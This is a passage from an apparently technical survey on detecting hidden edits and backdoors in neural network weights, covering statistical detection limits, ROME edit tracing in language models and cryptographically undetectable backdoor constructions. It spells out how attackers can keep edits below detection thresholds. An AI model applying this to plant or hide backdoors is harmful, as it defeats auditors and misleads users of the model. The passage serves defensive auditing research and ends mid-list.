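Below the boundary, the scan is no longer the best test, even for small blocks, and the plain sum does as well as any test up to a constant factor. The sum test is still of little use to an auditor. For a 32 × 32 block of edits of size 0.7, its error rates add up to 0.93, compared with 1.00 for guessing.

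Exactly on the boundary, as the matrix grows, the total error tends to 1/2 for a block of any fixed size and to 1/2ˢ for s scattered edits. Each scattered edit has its own even chance of exceeding the noise ceiling, but a block has only one because the scan depends on the block's total.

### A single neuron

Editing one whole neuron falls outside the assumptions of Butucea and Ingster, since the block has a single row and takes in every column. Knight and Chhor (2026), in *Minimax optimal submatrix detection*, cover this case along with every other shape. They prove that the smallest detectable shift satisfies, up to constant factors that depend only on the error rate the auditor accepts,

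a² ≍ min{ψ₁ + ψ₂, φ₁, φ₂}, where

- ψ₁ = (1/s) log(1 + (q/t²) log(e·B)), with B the number of ways to choose s rows out of p
- φ₁ = (p/s²) log(1 + q/t²)

and ψ₂ and φ₂ are the same expressions with rows and columns exchanged. The φ terms belong to quick tests, which total every column or every row, discard the small totals and add up the squares of the rest. The ψ terms require a search over sets of rows or columns.

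For a full row of the 4096 × 4096 matrix, the smallest term is φ₂, and the formula gives 0.045 up to a constant. A direct calculation supplies the constant. The auditor totals each of the 4,096 rows and looks at the largest total. At 5% false alarms and 5% misses, this test detects a common shift of 0.09. If the shifts within the row have random signs, the auditor compares sums of squares instead, and the shifts must be about 0.37 to be detected. If the attacker scattered 4,096 edits of 0.5 each over the matrix, the false-alarm and miss rates of any test would add up to at least 0.71. Edits concentrated in one neuron are therefore much easier to detect than edits scattered over the matrix.

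### The scan is too slow to run

No known algorithm computes the scan quickly for blocks of arbitrary rows and columns, and checking all 10¹⁶⁰ of them is impossible. In their simulations, Butucea and Ingster used a shortcut that starts from a random set of rows, picks the columns with the largest totals over those rows, then picks the rows with the largest totals over those columns, and continues until the block's total stops growing. They repeated this from 10,000 random starts. For a 20 × 20 block in a 500 × 500 matrix, the miss rate passed one half near the predicted boundary of 0.80, at a false alarm rate of about 1%.

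This success may not carry over to larger matrices. A random start in their simulation contained 0.8 of an edited row on average, but a random choice of 32 rows out of 4,096 contains only a quarter of one, so the search starts with less signal. Knight and Chhor also describe a result by Ma and Wu, who showed that if a widely believed conjecture about hidden groups in random graphs is true, fast tests must fail on some blocks that the scan can detect. An auditor who uses higher criticism instead needs edits of about 2.8 to detect the 32 × 32 block, which is no better than if the attacker had scattered them.

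### Rank-one edits in Gaussian noise

A rank-one edit can change every entry of a matrix by a very small amount. The test for such edits uses singular values. The largest singular value of a matrix is the greatest factor by which it stretches any input, and the corresponding singular vectors are the input direction it stretches most and the resulting output direction. Computers find this value and its vectors quickly, even for large matrices.

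If the weight difference is pure Gaussian noise with noise scale σ, the largest singular value of a p × q matrix lies close to σ(√p + √q). Add a rank-one edit of norm θ, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved that in large matrices the largest singular value moves only if θ exceeds a threshold. In their scaling, where the noise variance is 1/q, the threshold is (p/q)^(1/4). Multiplying by σ√q converts this to weight differences:

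threshold = σ(pq)^(1/4).

When θ is above the threshold of (pq)^(1/4), the largest singular value is √((p + θ²)(q + θ²))/θ, with both measured in units of σ. At the threshold, this equals √p + √q, the edge of the noise. Below the threshold, the largest singular value stays at that edge, and the top singular vectors are unrelated to the edit.

For the 4096 × 4096 matrix, the noise edge is 64 + 64 = 128 and the threshold is 64. An edit of norm 64 spread evenly over the 16.8 million entries changes each by 64/4096, or about 1.6% of a noise standard deviation. If an auditor ignored the pattern and used the chi-square test, the edit would need a norm of about 138 to be detected with 5% false alarms and 5% misses, so using the pattern roughly halves the limit here.

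An edit below the threshold still leaves some evidence. El Alaoui and Jordan (2018), in *Detection limits in the high-dimensional spiked rectangular model*, calculated how well the likelihood ratio test does there. The sum of its two error rates tends to

erfc(¼ √(−log(1 − x⁴))),

where x is the edit's norm divided by the threshold and erfc is the complementary error function, which falls from 1 towards 0 as its argument grows. When the edit's directions are uniformly random, this test depends on the full list of singular values, so it picks up slight shifts among them even though the largest one does not move.

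| Norm of the edit | Largest singular value | Squared overlap of top singular vector with edit | Lowest possible sum of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 128 | 0 | 0.93 |
| 48 | 128 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 60 | 128 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 80 | 131.2 | 0.36 | near 0 |
| 128 | 160 | 0.75 | near 0 |

These are large-matrix limits, but they should be a fair guide at this size because the largest singular value of the noise varies by only about 0.2 between random matrices. An edit of norm 60 is weakly detectable, but the auditor can't learn anything about what the edit does from the top singular vector. At norm 80, the auditor can detect the edit and begin to reconstruct its direction.

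An attacker can also split a change among several perpendicular directions. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi show that when there are only a few directions, each has to pass the threshold by itself. Four directions of norm 50 have a combined norm of 100, but none moves the largest singular value.

The error formula applies to edits that spread evenly over the rows and columns. El Alaoui and Jordan prove it all the way up to the threshold only when the entries of both directions are equal in size and random in sign, and they expect some other patterns to be detectable at smaller norms. Edits to a block or a single neuron are also rank-one, and they can be detected well below the threshold. The 32 × 32 block with edits of 0.90 has a norm of only 29, less than half the threshold, yet the scan would find it. A single neuron with random signs becomes detectable at a norm of about 23. The rank-one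 edits that can stay hidden at the largest norm are therefore those spread over the whole matrix. Finding concentrated edits below the spectral threshold can take an enormous amount of computation, as in sparse PCA detection.

### Detecting ROME edits in language models

One could test the threshold directly by adding rank-one edits of increasing norm to honestly fine-tuned models and recording the norm at which the largest singular value of the weight difference begins to rise. The published experiments on knowledge edits were designed to answer other questions, although some of their results are relevant to the theory.

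One of these experiments has no noise. In *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) assume that someone holds the weights from immediately before and after the edit, so the difference between them is the edit itself. The rank of this difference indicates how many facts the editor changed. Multiplying the difference by C undoes the distortion introduced by the editing formula, and the singular vectors of the product span the internal representations of the edited subjects. Sun and colleagues compared these with the representations of candidate subjects and recovered more than 99% of the edited subjects in Llama 3 8B, though their list of candidates had to include the right answers. They also devised a countermeasure that lets an attacker who expects this analysis mislead it by mixing decoy subjects into the edit.

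Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, study the opposite case, in which the auditor has the edited matrix but no copy of the original, so the original weights act as the noise. They measured the cosine similarity between a ROME edit and the top singular direction of the edited matrix, then removed the top directions to test whether this restored the model's original answers.

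| Model | Similarity of top direction to edit | Original answers restored by removing one direction | Best result, removing up to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.98 | 87.1% | 94.5% |
| GPT-J | 0.77 | 32.3% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.20 | 5.5% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | below 0.77 | 31.9% | 62.9% |

In GPT2-XL the edit behaves much as the theory predicts for an edit several times above the threshold. Llama 3 fits less well. If its original weights were pure noise, a similarity of 0.20 would indicate an edit barely above the threshold, and the next few singular directions would show no trace of it. But Youssef and colleagues found higher similarities for the second, third and fourth directions than for the first, probably because training gives a weight matrix strong directions of its own, which mix with the edit. The experiments are consistent with the idea that a strong rank-one edit shows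 up among the leading singular values. They do not confirm the threshold value (pq)^(1/4), because none varied the norm of the edit and trained weights are not the independent Gaussian noise that the theorem requires.

The same work includes a check similar to the sum test, which measures the average pairwise similarity of a matrix's rows. In the two GPT models, more than 80% of the rows of a ROME edit point the same way, so the edit makes the matrix's rows more alike. For one type of fact in GPT2-XL, the average similarity rose by a factor of more than 175, which made the edited matrices easy to pick out. In Llama 3, the check fails for the same reason as the sum test. About half the rows of the edit point each way, so their contributions cancel and the average similarity hardly changes.

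Youssef and colleagues also trained a decoder on 600 edited matrices to name the new answer that an edit inserts, such as the false location of a landmark. It was right for 99% of ROME edits in GPT2-XL, 96% in Llama 3 and 91% in Qwen2.5. Every matrix in the test had an edit, so these figures don't measure how often an auditor would raise a false alarm. For a method called AlphaEdit, the decoder succeeded less than 3% of the time. AlphaEdit restricts its changes to directions hardly used by the knowledge it is meant to preserve, and its edits do not stand out among the leading singular values. Restoring even 64% of the original answers in Llama 3 required removing 2,162 directions. Rank alone therefore does not make an edit easy to spot in an unfamiliar matrix.

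An auditor who already suspects particular facts can also detect edits from the model's behaviour. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, trained a classifier on the model's internal activations and output probabilities. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of edits found, was 91–98% for ROME edits in two GPT models and 74–89% for MEMIT edits. The training and test examples came from the same editing method, so these scores do not measure how well the classifier would detect edits made by an unknown method.

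ROME and MEMIT edits are low-rank, and they may also depend on a shared subset of weights. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) trained a single on-off mask over the edited weights and found that applying it reversed 80% of the edits used in training and more than 70% of new ones. Applying the mask during editing cut the editing success rate from 98% to 38%. If unrelated edits do depend on the same weights, an auditor can search that subset instead of the whole matrix and detect fainter edits. But an attacker who uses a different editing method need not rely on those weights.

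## What noise does an edit have to hide in?

Every detection limit is a multiple of the noise scale, which depends on what the auditor can compare the suspect model with. Suppose an attacker adds 0.001 to each of 4,000 weights at unrelated positions in a model with a billion weights. Suppose also that the model's weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, and that clean fine-tunes of the same base model vary around their average by 0.0005 at each position. If the noise is independent and Gaussian, the auditor's prospects of detecting the edit are as follows.

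| What the auditor has | Noise scale | Size of each edit in noise standard deviations | Best possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact trusted copy | 0 | unlimited | finds even a single edit |
| Base model and clean fine-tunes | 0.0005 | 2.0 | misses about three quarters of tampered models at 5% false alarms |
| Suspect model alone | 0.02 | 0.05 | error rates add up to at least 0.997 |

A standard deviation of 0.02 is typical of real models. In *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, Ding (2026) fitted curves to the weights of five Pythia language models, and the fits imply typical standard deviations between 0.017 and 0.025. The spread of 0.0005 for fine-tunes is an assumption, since the actual spread depends on the learning rate, the data and the length of training.

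If the auditor has no reference, the attacker could make about 2 million such edits, all of the same sign, before the sum test would detect them with 5% false positives and 5% false negatives. Even that many edits would move the average weight by only 0.000002, and the auditor does not know the original average that precisely.

### Exact copies and repeated training

An auditor with an exact copy needs only a checksum such as SHA-256, a short digest of the file that changes if a single bit does. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, points out that a matching checksum is only as trustworthy as the digest it matches. An attacker who can replace both the model and its published digest can make them match. A digest signed by the original developer prevents this but shows only that the file is the one the developer released, so a backdoor already in that release passes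 the check.

Converting a file to a less precise number format adds a little noise. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values around 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding moves a weight by at most about 0.00006. Because rounding can't exceed this limit, a single discrepancy of 0.001 in such a weight would prove that something else changed it. The auditor can also round the trusted copy in the same way and then compare the two files exactly.

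Someone who holds the training data, code and random seed could instead repeat the training and compare the results. Two runs may still differ, because computers round after each arithmetic step, so the result depends on the order of the steps. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, but adding the two small numbers first gives 1.01. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, sometimes in a different order on each run, and thousands of training steps can amplify the differences. Tanveer also notes that fixed settings do not guarantee identical runs across different software, hardware and numerical precision.

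The auditor can eliminate the noise by using identical equipment and a fixed order of operations, or can run the training several times and measure how much the results vary. Either way, the check takes at least as much computation as the original training. If the supplied training data contain the poisoned examples, the repeated run will also produce the same backdoor, and the comparison won't detect it.

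### Fine-tunes of a known base model

For a customer who ordered a fine-tuned model, the noise is the variation among clean fine-tunes, which can be much smaller than the total change that fine-tuning makes. The auditor can remove whatever the clean fine-tunes have in common by subtracting their average. In one of Tanveer's measurements, two GPT-2 models fine-tuned on the same text with different random seeds had an average divergence of 0.057 between their output distributions, compared with 0.862 between the base model and a fine-tune. This suggests that clean fine-tunes may have a lot in common, but the measurement compares outputs, and the weights could behave differently.

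The clean fine-tunes must also resemble the job the supplier was asked to do. Tanveer compared a backdoored fine-tune of Llama 3.2 3B with a harmless one that used the same LoRA settings but about half as many examples. A test scored each row of the weight matrices by how unusual the size of its change was, and flagged scores above 3. The highest score was 14.64 in the backdoored model and 14.08 in the harmless one. A score of 14 would practically never occur under a Gaussian null, so a Gaussian test would wrongly give overwhelming evidence of tampering in the harmless model. A single pair of models can't establish how often such errors happen.

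### Independently trained networks

A second model of the same design, trained separately on the same data, is a poor substitute for a shared base. Swapping two hidden neurons does not change what a network computes if their rows and columns of weights move with them. A layer of 4,096 neurons has about 10^13,000 possible orders, and separate training runs will almost certainly end up with different ones. The weight in row 7, column 12 therefore has a different role in each network.

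Subtracting one network from the other makes the edit harder to detect. The difference between two unrelated weights, each with a standard deviation of 0.02, has a standard deviation of 0.028. The edit of 0.001 is then only 0.035 standard deviations of the noise, down from 0.05 without a reference. Reordering one network's neurons to match the other's can help, but separately trained networks don't generally learn identical neurons.

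Fine-tunes avoid this problem because they keep the neuron order of their base model. If a supplier shuffles the neurons of a fine-tuned model, the auditor can undo the shuffle. In the running example, a row of 4,096 weights is about 0.03 away from its counterpart in an average of clean fine-tunes and about 1.8 away from any other row. With independently trained models, the auditor can still compare quantities that do not depend on the order, such as singular values or the histogram of a matrix's entries.

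### Do trained weights look like Gaussian noise?

The limits for the suspect alone assume that its clean weights are independent draws from a bell curve. Researchers often test a related idea with the Marchenko–Pastur law, which predicts how the singular values of a large random matrix are distributed when its entries are independent and have equal variance. The upper end of the predicted range is σ(√p + √q), which is the noise edge for low-rank edits.

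Some trained matrices fit the Marchenko–Pastur law and others don't, even within one network. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) compares two matrices from the same image model. One has 99.73% of its spectrum in the random bulk and a fitting error of 0.01, while the other has 73% in the bulk and an error of 0.74. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (2025), which treats a trained matrix as learned signal plus random noise, also describes the fit as good in some cases. The threshold for rank-one edits may therefore be a fair guide for some layers but useless for others.

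Even a good fit to the bulk of the singular values does not rule out large ones outside it. According to *SETOL* (2025), modest correlations between matrix entries produce a few large outliers without changing the rest of the spectrum. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) treats everything beyond the noise edge as learned structure, though it calls the threshold approximate because trained weights are not Gaussian.

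A planted direction can look just like a learned one to an auditor. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, planted backdoors in image classifiers along directions that the networks already used to separate two classes. They argue that a singular value above the noise edge could come from a learned feature just as easily as from a backdoor, and that no general method can distinguish them. They conjecture that no practical test would work for an auditor without a clean model, but have not proved it, partly because nobody has a mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed.

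The Marchenko–Pastur law holds for many distributions besides the bell curve, so we also can't infer much about individual entries from it. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) states that the entries of well-trained models typically follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the bell curve, and that the law still applies once the entries are shuffled. The entries' distribution matters when testing for scattered edits, because those tests depend on the entries themselves.

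Ding's measurements suggest that most weights follow a distribution closer to the bell curve. Ding fitted a shape number to the sizes of the weights in each matrix, which would be about 1.20 for Gaussian (bell-curve) weights and 1 for Laplace weights. In the feed-forward layers of 12 language models from seven families, each model's median was between 1.186 and 1.204. The query and key matrices, which control where a model directs its attention, had lower medians of 1.10–1.16 in five models and 0.76–0.99 in two OLMo models.

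*Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models* (2025) proposes that the bell curve arises because most of what we see in the weights is noise, which hides a sparse learned part. In its simulations, adding enough Gaussian noise to a sparse matrix produces a similar histogram. This makes the explanation plausible, but other processes could produce the same histogram.

Ding's fits leave out the largest and smallest 10% of weights, but rare edits would show up among the largest. In all eight models for which Ding could examine individual layers, training without tampering had produced isolated weights far outside the main distribution. If weights were Gaussian, the largest in a layer would be about 2 times the 99th percentile. In a typical layer of these models, it was between 6.6 and 27.7 times, depending on the model, and in one layer it was 107 times.

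These outliers emerge during ordinary training. At the first step of training Pythia-70m, the tail matched the fitted curve. By step 5,000, one weight had reached about 1.0, and by the end it was 1.2. Under the Gaussian theory, an auditor with only the suspect could detect a single edit of 0.16 (8.1 standard deviations) with 5% errors of each kind, but an edit that size would not stand out next to a natural outlier of 1.2.

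Untampered weights can form the kind of mixture that sparse-signal tests look for. Ding found a second population of unusually small weights in the early layers of all seven Qwen models with 3 billion or more parameters, but in none of the four with 1.5 billion. A test of whether all the weights in a layer came from one distribution would wrongly flag the larger models as tampered with.

### False alarms from a slightly wrong tail

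A small error in the assumed noise distribution is enough to ruin a test on a billion weights. The largest-entry test has a 5% false-alarm rate with a cut-off of 6.46 standard deviations, which a clean weight exceeds about once in 20 billion draws. The table shows what happens at that cut-off when the noise differs slightly from what the auditor assumed.

| Actual noise | Clean weights above the cut-off, on average | False alarm rate |
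|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, as assumed | 0.05 | 5% |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 5% larger | 0.37 | 31% |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 10% larger | 2.1 | 88% |
| Student's t with 10 degrees of freedom, same variance | 14,000 | practically 100% |
| Laplace, same variance | 54,000 | practically 100% |

A Student's t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom looks very much like a normal distribution when plotted. Its excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, is 1. Ding found values of about 4 to 10 in typical layers and 446 in the most extreme layer.

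Higher criticism is even more sensitive to errors in the noise scale, because it also uses the many moderately large differences. In the earlier example, 4,000 edits of 3.0 standard deviations pushed about 91 extra weights past a cut-off of 5.0, on top of the 287 expected by chance. If the noise is 1% wider than the auditor believes, a clean model would have 83 extra weights past the same cut-off. At a cut-off of 2.0, its excess would be more than 200 standard deviations of the count, far above the critical value of about 3.4. The auditor would have to know the noise scale to within about 0.004% to keep this error below one standard deviation at every cut-off.

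### Detection limits for other kinds of noise

If the auditor knows the true null distribution, heavy tails need not cause false alarms, but the detection limits change. Cai and Wu derive the boundary for a general null distribution from the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the edit explains an observed value than clean noise does. Take the value that a clean weight exceeds with probability n^(−s), and write the ratio there as γ(s) log n. (For a symmetric null, use whichever tail gives the larger ratio.) Under mild conditions, tests can detect edits whose rarity β is below

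β* = ½ + max{0, sup over s ≥ 0 of [γ(s) − s + min(s, 1)/2]},

and no test can detect rarer ones. Gaussian noise gives the familiar curve. For Laplace noise with density proportional to e^(−|x|) and a shift of r log n, γ(s) = s − |s − r|. The supremum is at s = r, so β* = (1 + r)/2 for r up to 1, and the boundary is r = 2β − 1. Dividing the shift by √2, the standard deviation of this noise, gives the limits for a billion weights:

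| Edited weights | Boundary with Gaussian noise | Boundary with Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|
| about 4,000 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| about 180 | 3.2 | 7.3 |
| about 8 | 4.4 | 11.7 |
| 1 | 6.4 | 14.7 |

Both columns are in noise standard deviations. With Gaussian noise, the evidence from a single weight keeps growing as its value becomes more extreme, but Laplace noise limits the log-likelihood ratio to the size of the shift. One very extreme weight is therefore much weaker evidence under Laplace noise than under Gaussian noise. An attacker who makes only a few edits benefits most from the heavier Laplace tails.

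Correlations can instead make an edit easier to detect. *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise* (Hall and Jin, 2009) shows that independent noise is the hardest case for an auditor who knows how the entries are correlated. Suppose two weights have a correlation of 0.6 and only one of them may have been edited. The auditor can use the other to predict part of its noise, which leaves noise with 0.8 of the original standard deviation. An edit of 2.0 standard deviations is then as easy to detect as one of 2.5 would be in independent noise. For entries in a sequence whose correlation is 0.5 between neighbours and halves with each further step, Hall and Jin's result lowers the detection boundary for 4,000 edits from 2.0 to 1.6 standard deviations.

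This advantage is hard to obtain in practice. A billion weights have about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairwise correlations, but 30 clean fine-tunes reveal at most 29 independent directions of variation. Hall and Jin's theorem also assumes that correlations fade with distance along the sequence, but hidden neurons have no natural order.

An auditor who ignores the correlations may do worse than the theory for independent noise predicts. Hall and Jin warn that standard higher criticism performs poorly in correlated noise because it treats each entry separately. In an extreme case, if clean weights moved in groups of 100 identical values, the number of weights above a cut-off of 5.0 would still average 287, but its standard deviation would rise from 17 to about 170. About a third of clean models would then have an excess at least as large as the 91 extra weights.

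### Estimating the null from a few clean models

In practice the auditor has to estimate the noise from clean fine-tunes, for example by computing a separate average and standard deviation for each weight. Khilar used five clean fine-tunes, and with so few, some of the estimated standard deviations will be far too small by chance. Even if the noise is perfectly Gaussian, the largest-entry test then needs a cut-off of about 540 estimated standard deviations to keep false alarms at 5%. In the running example, that corresponds to an edit of 0.27, more than ten times the size of a typical weight. With 30 clean fine-tunes, the cut-off falls to about 10 estimated standard deviations.

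Pooling the weights of a whole matrix gives a far more precise estimate of the noise scale, but it assumes that all the weights have the same one. If half of them are 20% quieter than the average and the other half 17% noisier, the pooled estimate gets the overall variance right but underestimates how often large deviations occur. Among a billion weights, seven or eight unedited ones would exceed the cut-off of 6.46 on average, instead of 0.05.

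Geneticists face the same difficulty when they test thousands of genes at once. Donoho and Jin describe a gap between the theoretical null and the one that fits the data, and correct for it by subtracting the scores' mean and dividing by their standard deviation. In a leukaemia data set with 3,571 genes, higher criticism then gave a score of 6.1. The p-value for that score was about 0.00005 when they simulated independent Gaussian noise, but about 0.01, roughly 200 times larger, when they shuffled the actual data to remove any real signal.

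An auditor can rescale weight differences in the same way. This preserves evidence of sparse tampering, because a few thousand edits hardly affect the average or standard deviation of a billion entries. But it may hide dense tampering, because small random shifts to every weight show up mainly as extra variance, which rescaling removes.

The auditor can also avoid assuming any distribution for individual weights. The auditor computes a score for the suspect and for each clean fine-tune, and flags the suspect if its score is the highest. If all the models come from the same honest process, the suspect scores highest by chance with probability 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of clean fine-tunes. The false alarm rate is therefore 17% with five clean fine-tunes and 3.2% with 30. Reaching 5% takes 19 and reaching 0.1% takes 999, unless the auditor assumes a shape for the tail of the scores.

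## Can an edit be detectable in principle and out of reach of any feasible computation?

The best test may take too long to run, even for an auditor who knows the noise exactly. The scan for an edited 32 × 32 block, for example, would have to check about 10¹⁶⁰ blocks. Cryptographers have used this kind of computational limit to design backdoors. A computer with unlimited power could detect them, but no practical computer can if certain unproven assumptions hold.

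### Sparse PCA detection

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which data vary most. In sparse PCA detection, the auditor has t samples, each a list of d numbers, and chooses between two hypotheses:

- null hypothesis: every sample follows N(0, I), so all d coordinates are independent with variance 1
- alternative: every sample follows N(0, I + θvvᵀ), where v is an unknown direction of length 1 with only k non-zero coordinates

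Under the alternative, the variance is 1 + θ along v and still 1 in every perpendicular direction. In a network, one sample might be the standardised changes to the d input weights of a single neuron, so a layer with t neurons gives t samples.

Suppose the k non-zero coordinates of v are equal in size. A thorough auditor measures the variance of the samples along all N directions of this form. On clean data, each measurement differs from 1 by about √(2/t), and the largest of the N measurements exceeds 1 by about √(2 log N) times that amount. Since log N is roughly k log d, the true direction stands out once θ exceeds about 2√(k log d / t).

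A quicker method measures the variance of each coordinate separately. This leaves only d measurements to compare, but each edited coordinate has just θ/k of extra variance, so it stands out only when θ/k exceeds about 2√(log d / t). Statisticians usually drop the factor of 2 and write the two limits as follows:

- information limit: √(k log d / t)
- computational limit: k√(log d / t)

No test works far below the information limit, and no known polynomial-time test works far below the computational limit, which is √k times higher. The formula for the computational limit applies when k is well below √d. For larger k, a test based on the largest singular value is a better fast test, with threshold θ = √(d/t).

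Take a layer of 4,096 neurons with 4,096 inputs each, and a hidden direction with k = 16. The formulas give an information limit of 0.18 and a computational limit of 0.72. With the constants restored, the three tests compare like this:

| Test | Directions to check | θ at which the edit starts to stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Every direction with 16 equal coordinates | about 10⁴⁹ | 0.37 |
| Largest singular value | found directly | 1.0 |
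| One coordinate at a time | 4,096 | 1.4 |

At θ = 0.5, the exhaustive search would almost never miss the edit, because the variance along the true direction would be about 1.50, while chance produces at most about 1.37 among clean directions. But a computer that checked a billion billion directions a second would need more than 10²³ years to finish. Both fast tests would usually miss the edit. The largest singular value would stay where it was, and the variance of each of the 16 edited coordinates would rise by only 1.4 times its typical random fluctuation. Higher criticism would not help much, since detecting 16 shifts among 4,096 coordinates requires shifts of about 1.7 fluctuations. Some searches are faster than checking every direction, but none known runs in polynomial time.

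### Planted clique

The failure to find a fast test does not prove that none exists. The main evidence that none exists comes from the planted clique problem, which researchers have studied for longer. The problem starts with a graph of n points in which each pair is joined with probability one half. Someone may then choose k of the points and join all of them to each other, forming a clique. The task is to decide from the resulting graph whether anyone added the clique.

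*Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) describes a gap between what exhaustive search and known polynomial-time algorithms can detect. A random graph on n points already contains cliques of about 2 log₂ n points, so a larger clique is evidence of planting, and exhaustive search can find it. The known polynomial-time algorithms work only for cliques whose size is at least some constant times √n. In a graph with a million points, exhaustive search can detect a planted clique of more than about 40 points, but the fast algorithms work only if the clique has hundreds.

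Kunisky and Mao lowered the constant in front of √n. The best earlier algorithm with a running time nearly proportional to the size of the graph needed cliques of 0.61√n, or about 610 points in this example. Theirs needs 0.33√n, or about 330, and takes about as long as multiplying two n × n matrices. A slower version works for cliques as small as 0.076√n, but its running time grows like n^4.2, which is about 10²⁵ steps for a million points, so even a polynomial-time test can be impractical. None of these algorithms works when the clique grows more slowly than √n.

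The planted clique conjecture states that no polynomial-time algorithm can detect cliques smaller than about √n. Decades of attempts have failed to find such an algorithm, and several broad families of algorithms provably fail in this range, including those that compute low-degree polynomials of the graph's edges. Proving the conjecture for every polynomial-time algorithm would also prove that P ≠ NP, so nobody expects a proof soon.

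In 2013 Quentin Berthet and Philippe Rigollet connected this conjecture to sparse PCA by turning graphs into samples. A fast sparse PCA test that succeeded well below the computational limit would also detect planted cliques that no known fast algorithm can find. So if the planted clique conjecture is true, sparse PCA detection is hard in that range.

### Undetectable backdoors by design

Goldwasser and colleagues used hardness results like these to build backdoors. They consider a black-box auditor, who can only run the model on chosen inputs, and a white-box auditor, who also sees every weight and the training data. In both cases, the guarantee is that no feasible computation lets the auditor reliably distinguish the backdoored model from one that honest training would produce.

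Their black-box construction works for any classifier by adding a hidden check for a digital signature, which changes the model's output only on inputs that carry a valid signature. Without the key, an auditor cannot feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. Even someone who has seen triggered inputs can't make new ones. However, the check is part of the network, and Eggen and colleagues point out that an auditor who inspects the weights can easily find it.

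The white-box constructions are for simpler networks, whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data but chooses those weights dishonestly. One construction uses a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Honest training draws each unit's input weights from N(0, I), while the attacker draws them from N(0, I + θvvᵀ), where v is a sparse vector. Telling these two distributions apart is exactly the sparse PCA problem. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds a multiple of v to an input. This spreads out the units' values, which raises their average because negative values become zero. The network's output depends on whether this average passes a threshold, so the change can flip the decision.

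The other construction uses random Fourier features. This method computes cos(2π(g·x + b)) for many random vectors g and random offsets b, then fits a linear classifier to the results. The attacker picks a secret vector s and draws each g so that g·s is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which flips the sign of every feature and therefore of the classifier's output.

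These vectors g lie in thin, evenly spaced layers along the secret direction, but look like ordinary Gaussian noise in other directions. Distinguishing them from true Gaussian vectors is a version of the continuous learning with errors (CLWE) problem. CLWE derives from learning with errors (LWE), the problem of distinguishing noisy linear equations with a secret solution from random numbers. A fast algorithm for CLWE would also solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in high dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers.

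These two white-box guarantees differ in strength. The lattice problems underlie cryptography used in practice, and the best known attacks on them take exponential time. The advantage of any fast test against the ReLU construction tends to zero as the network grows, but Eggen and colleagues note that it is not negligible in the cryptographic sense, which would require it to shrink faster than any inverse power of the network's size.

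### An implementation with random Fourier features

The Fourier construction existed mainly as a set of proofs for four years, until Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built it with standard numerical software in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. Their main test model had 64 inputs and 1,200 features, and the secret vector used 10 of the 64 inputs. The backdoored model classified 68.8% of ordinary inputs correctly, against 68.4% for a clean model. Adding the secret vector to the inputs flipped 87% of its decisions, while adding a random vector flipped 49%, about what chance would give.

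In theory, the flip rate should be close to 100%. Collins and colleagues traced the shortfall to layers that were too thick, so g·s was not always close enough to a half-integer. With thinner layers, the flip rate rose to 99.8%.

They then compared the backdoored model with a clean one using six tests. Three were on the random vectors and included checks of whether individual entries followed a bell curve and whether any singular values lay outside the range expected for noise. The other three compared the models' outputs. None of the six showed a difference at the 5% level, and neither did further comparisons at ten settings, with secrets using between 8% and 50% of the inputs.

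This was the expected result, because the tests did not look for layers along an unknown direction. Collins and colleagues also applied the tests to pairs of clean models and again found no differences. This suggests that the tests seldom raise false alarms, but it does not show that they could detect a backdoor. The models were also small. A large computer could work through all of the roughly 1.5 × 10¹¹ ways to choose 10 inputs out of 64, although it would still have to find the direction within each choice. Collins and colleagues say that they did not check whether CLWE is hard at these sizes. Their experiment confirms that the backdoor works and passes routine statistical checks, but not that a determined search would fail to find it.

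### Extending the proof to pretrained classifiers

The networks in these proofs are much simpler than those that people download and use. Trained weights also have no known distribution, so a proof has nothing obvious to use as the null. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, get around this by adding noise of their own. Starting from a trained image classifier, they change some of the neurons in its final layers. If w is the list of a neuron's original input weights, the two versions to be compared are:

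- clean reference: w + η
- backdoored: w + η + ξs

Here η is Gaussian noise with variance τ² in every entry, s is a secret sparse direction shared by all the edited neurons in the layer, and ξ is a random number with variance σ², drawn separately for each neuron. Once the auditor subtracts w and divides by τ, the problem becomes sparse PCA detection with θ = σ²/τ².

To prove that detection is hard, Choudhary and colleagues suppose that someone has a fast backdoor detector and show how to use it for sparse PCA:

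1. Take t samples that may or may not contain a sparse direction.
2. Multiply them by τ and add one to the input weights of each of t neurons.
3. Run the detector on the resulting network.

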